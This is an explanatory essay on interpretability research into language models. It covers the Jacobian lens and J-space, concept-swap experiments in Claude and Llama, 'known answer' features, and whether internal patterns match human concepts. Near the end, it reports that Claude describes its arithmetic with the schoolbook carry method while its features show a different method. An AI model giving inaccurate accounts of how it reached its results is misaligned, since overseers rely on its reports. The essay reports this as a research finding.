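In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study that starts from the words a model could say, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. If h is the residual stream at that layer and U is the table of weights that the model uses to score possible next tokens, then

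scores = U × norm(Jh)

where norm adjusts the scale. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, because a Jacobian is a table of such effects. For each token in the vocabulary, it gives a direction that generally makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because a direction could also lead to a word in one particular context without having any general connection to it.

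The J-space consists of all the patterns one can make by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space's contents to the thoughts people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

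Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the activations. For example, 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant would become 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant, with everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

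Swapping the unspoken step, the animal, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first represented the animal and then used it to find the number. It also makes it less likely that the ant direction worked only because it already contained a trace of the answer "6".

In another test, the researchers computed a direction for the unspoken step without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the model's activations on various prompts that implied China, then subtracted the average for all the unspoken steps. Only 10–15% of the variance of such directions lay in the J-space, but swapping this part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest. The part of a pattern that matters most for reasoning can be small, so a researcher who compares whole patterns to find clusters may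 mostly be measuring the parts that matter less.

The same directions also work in different questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tried 192 combinations of swaps and questions, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer came first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

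Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is there. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
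| Say "hello" in this language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. To continue the text, Claude must have used information about the language that the swap left intact, perhaps from the passage itself. Claude can use the language of a text to choose the next word without using the pattern that lets it answer questions about that language. This is similar to the difference between telling "r" from "l" by ear and being able to think about the two sounds.

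Removing the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers also harmed some abilities much more than others. Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. It also remained much better at math problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it didn't have to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

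These results come from Anthropic's own models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Where recombination fails

The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, but they should work for every kind of concept if Claude can combine these patterns freely. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them with directions that don't match any single token. In the Dallas question, replacing Texas with something other than an American state also needed a stronger intervention.

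Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether the pattern for a relation stays the same when the form of the question changes. They started with function vectors, compact patterns for a task the model has picked up from examples in the prompt. These changed between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so they included more than the relation itself. A small set of attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) had stable patterns for relations between words, such as "antonym". But they found no stable linear pattern for the more abstract relations "previous" and "next", which they connect to language models' difficulty in extending such relations to new cases.

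This is consistent with the adder in Llama, which works for both numbers and months. The adder gives Llama a common way to calculate a result, and a model can have that without a single direction that stands for "next". Llama also has to turn each month into a number before using the adder, so the adder wouldn't help with a sequence that Llama can't number.

None of the swaps described here tests whether a model can use the same concepts in different roles. Each swap replaces one concept with another in the same role, as when China replaces France in a question about capitals. A harder test would exchange the roles in "John loves Mary" and check whether the model gives the right answers for "Mary loves John". The lens can't show these roles either, because it produces only a list of words.

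Even a successful intervention may not reproduce what the model normally does. For example, swapping the part of the China direction outside the J-space changed the answer in 28% of questions, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. So most of the effect came from later layers that converted the swap back into a change in the J-space. Without this control, the researchers might have concluded that the model reasons with both parts of the direction.

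Steering at high strength can cause the same problem. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular patterns ten times as large as usual to change Llama's sum, so the result doesn't show how much the patterns contribute at their normal size. Removing the 28 neurons is better evidence because it shows what happens without activity that the model normally has. The circle of months is easy to read from Llama's activations, but Llama doesn't add by moving around it. Earlier work found that changing a day's position on the weekday circle can still change the answer. This happens because the starting day affects which number the model adds.

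### When the pattern is wrong

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. This may be a case of what Harding calls misrepresentation.

Claude has features that are active when it can't answer a question, and others, which the researchers call "known answer" features, that suppress these when it knows the answer. The "known answer" features are active when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. They were inactive when the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and Claude said it couldn't name one. Several were weakly active on the question about Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

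If these features represent "I know the answer", they were wrong about Karpathy, and suppressing them prevented a false answer. But they might represent only "I know this name", which was true. The mistake would then be in later layers, which treated a familiar name as a sign that the model knew the answer. Whether the features were wrong therefore depends on their label, as with the cat and car neuron. To choose between the labels, researchers could ask Claude about obscure details of famous people's lives and check whether the features are still strongly active when it correctly says it doesn't know. If they are, "known name" would be a better label.

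A model can form the right internal pattern and still answer wrongly. Llama often fails on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" Feucht and colleagues took questions it had answered wrongly and copied its internal result into an addition problem. In 63% of these interventions, the model gave the correct sum (30 for the October question). In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month. Opiełka and colleagues report a similar result for relations, which a model can represent correctly even when its answer is wrong.

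An experiment with ambiguous words comes closer to separating the model's interpretation from the input. The Anthropic researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. As they gradually changed the proportions of the blend, the activations in the early layers changed gradually too. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to the pattern for one country and then switched abruptly to the pattern for the other. These later patterns depend on which country the model interprets the blend as, rather than on the exact proportions. But neither interpretation is wrong, because the sentence has no correct one.

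The Dallas question could be a clearer test. Researchers could look for cities that a model puts in the wrong state and check whether the pattern for the wrong state is active. If replacing it with the pattern for the right state corrected the model's answer about the capital, the original pattern would have misrepresented where the city is. If the pattern for the right state was already active, the mistake must have happened later.

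### A usable variable or our concept?

Some internal patterns work like variables in a computer program. The model sets their value in one place and uses it in another, and changing the value changes the result. The sum in Llama and the unspoken state in Claude are examples. But such a variable may not match the human concept researchers name it after.

Claude can describe one method of adding while using another. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the sum, works out the last digit separately, and then combines the results. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the answer, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, not the one they found in its features. Claude's explanation is therefore weak evidence about which concepts it used.

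The labels from the lens can also mislead. After Claude read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed words such as "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mostly animals, including some that hadn't appeared yet. The researchers think Claude was focusing on the category and representing it with the directions for its members. So when "whale" appears in the lens, it may be part of how the model represents animals in general rather than a thought about whales.

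This cluster is a candidate for a concept, although it consists of directions for animals rather than neurons. When the list changed from animals to colours, colour words quickly replaced the animals in the lens. To test whether Claude uses the whole cluster as a concept of animals, researchers could replace it with the cluster for colours and then ask Claude what kind of things the list contains.

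Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changes the model's answer for the number of legs from eight to six, but the same could happen if the first pattern stood for "small eight-legged animal". To decide whether the pattern matches our concept of a spider, researchers would also need cases where similar concepts give different answers. For example, scorpions have eight legs but aren't spiders. If a description of a scorpion activated the spider pattern just as strongly, and the model then wrongly answered that scorpions spin webs, the pattern would be broader than our concept.
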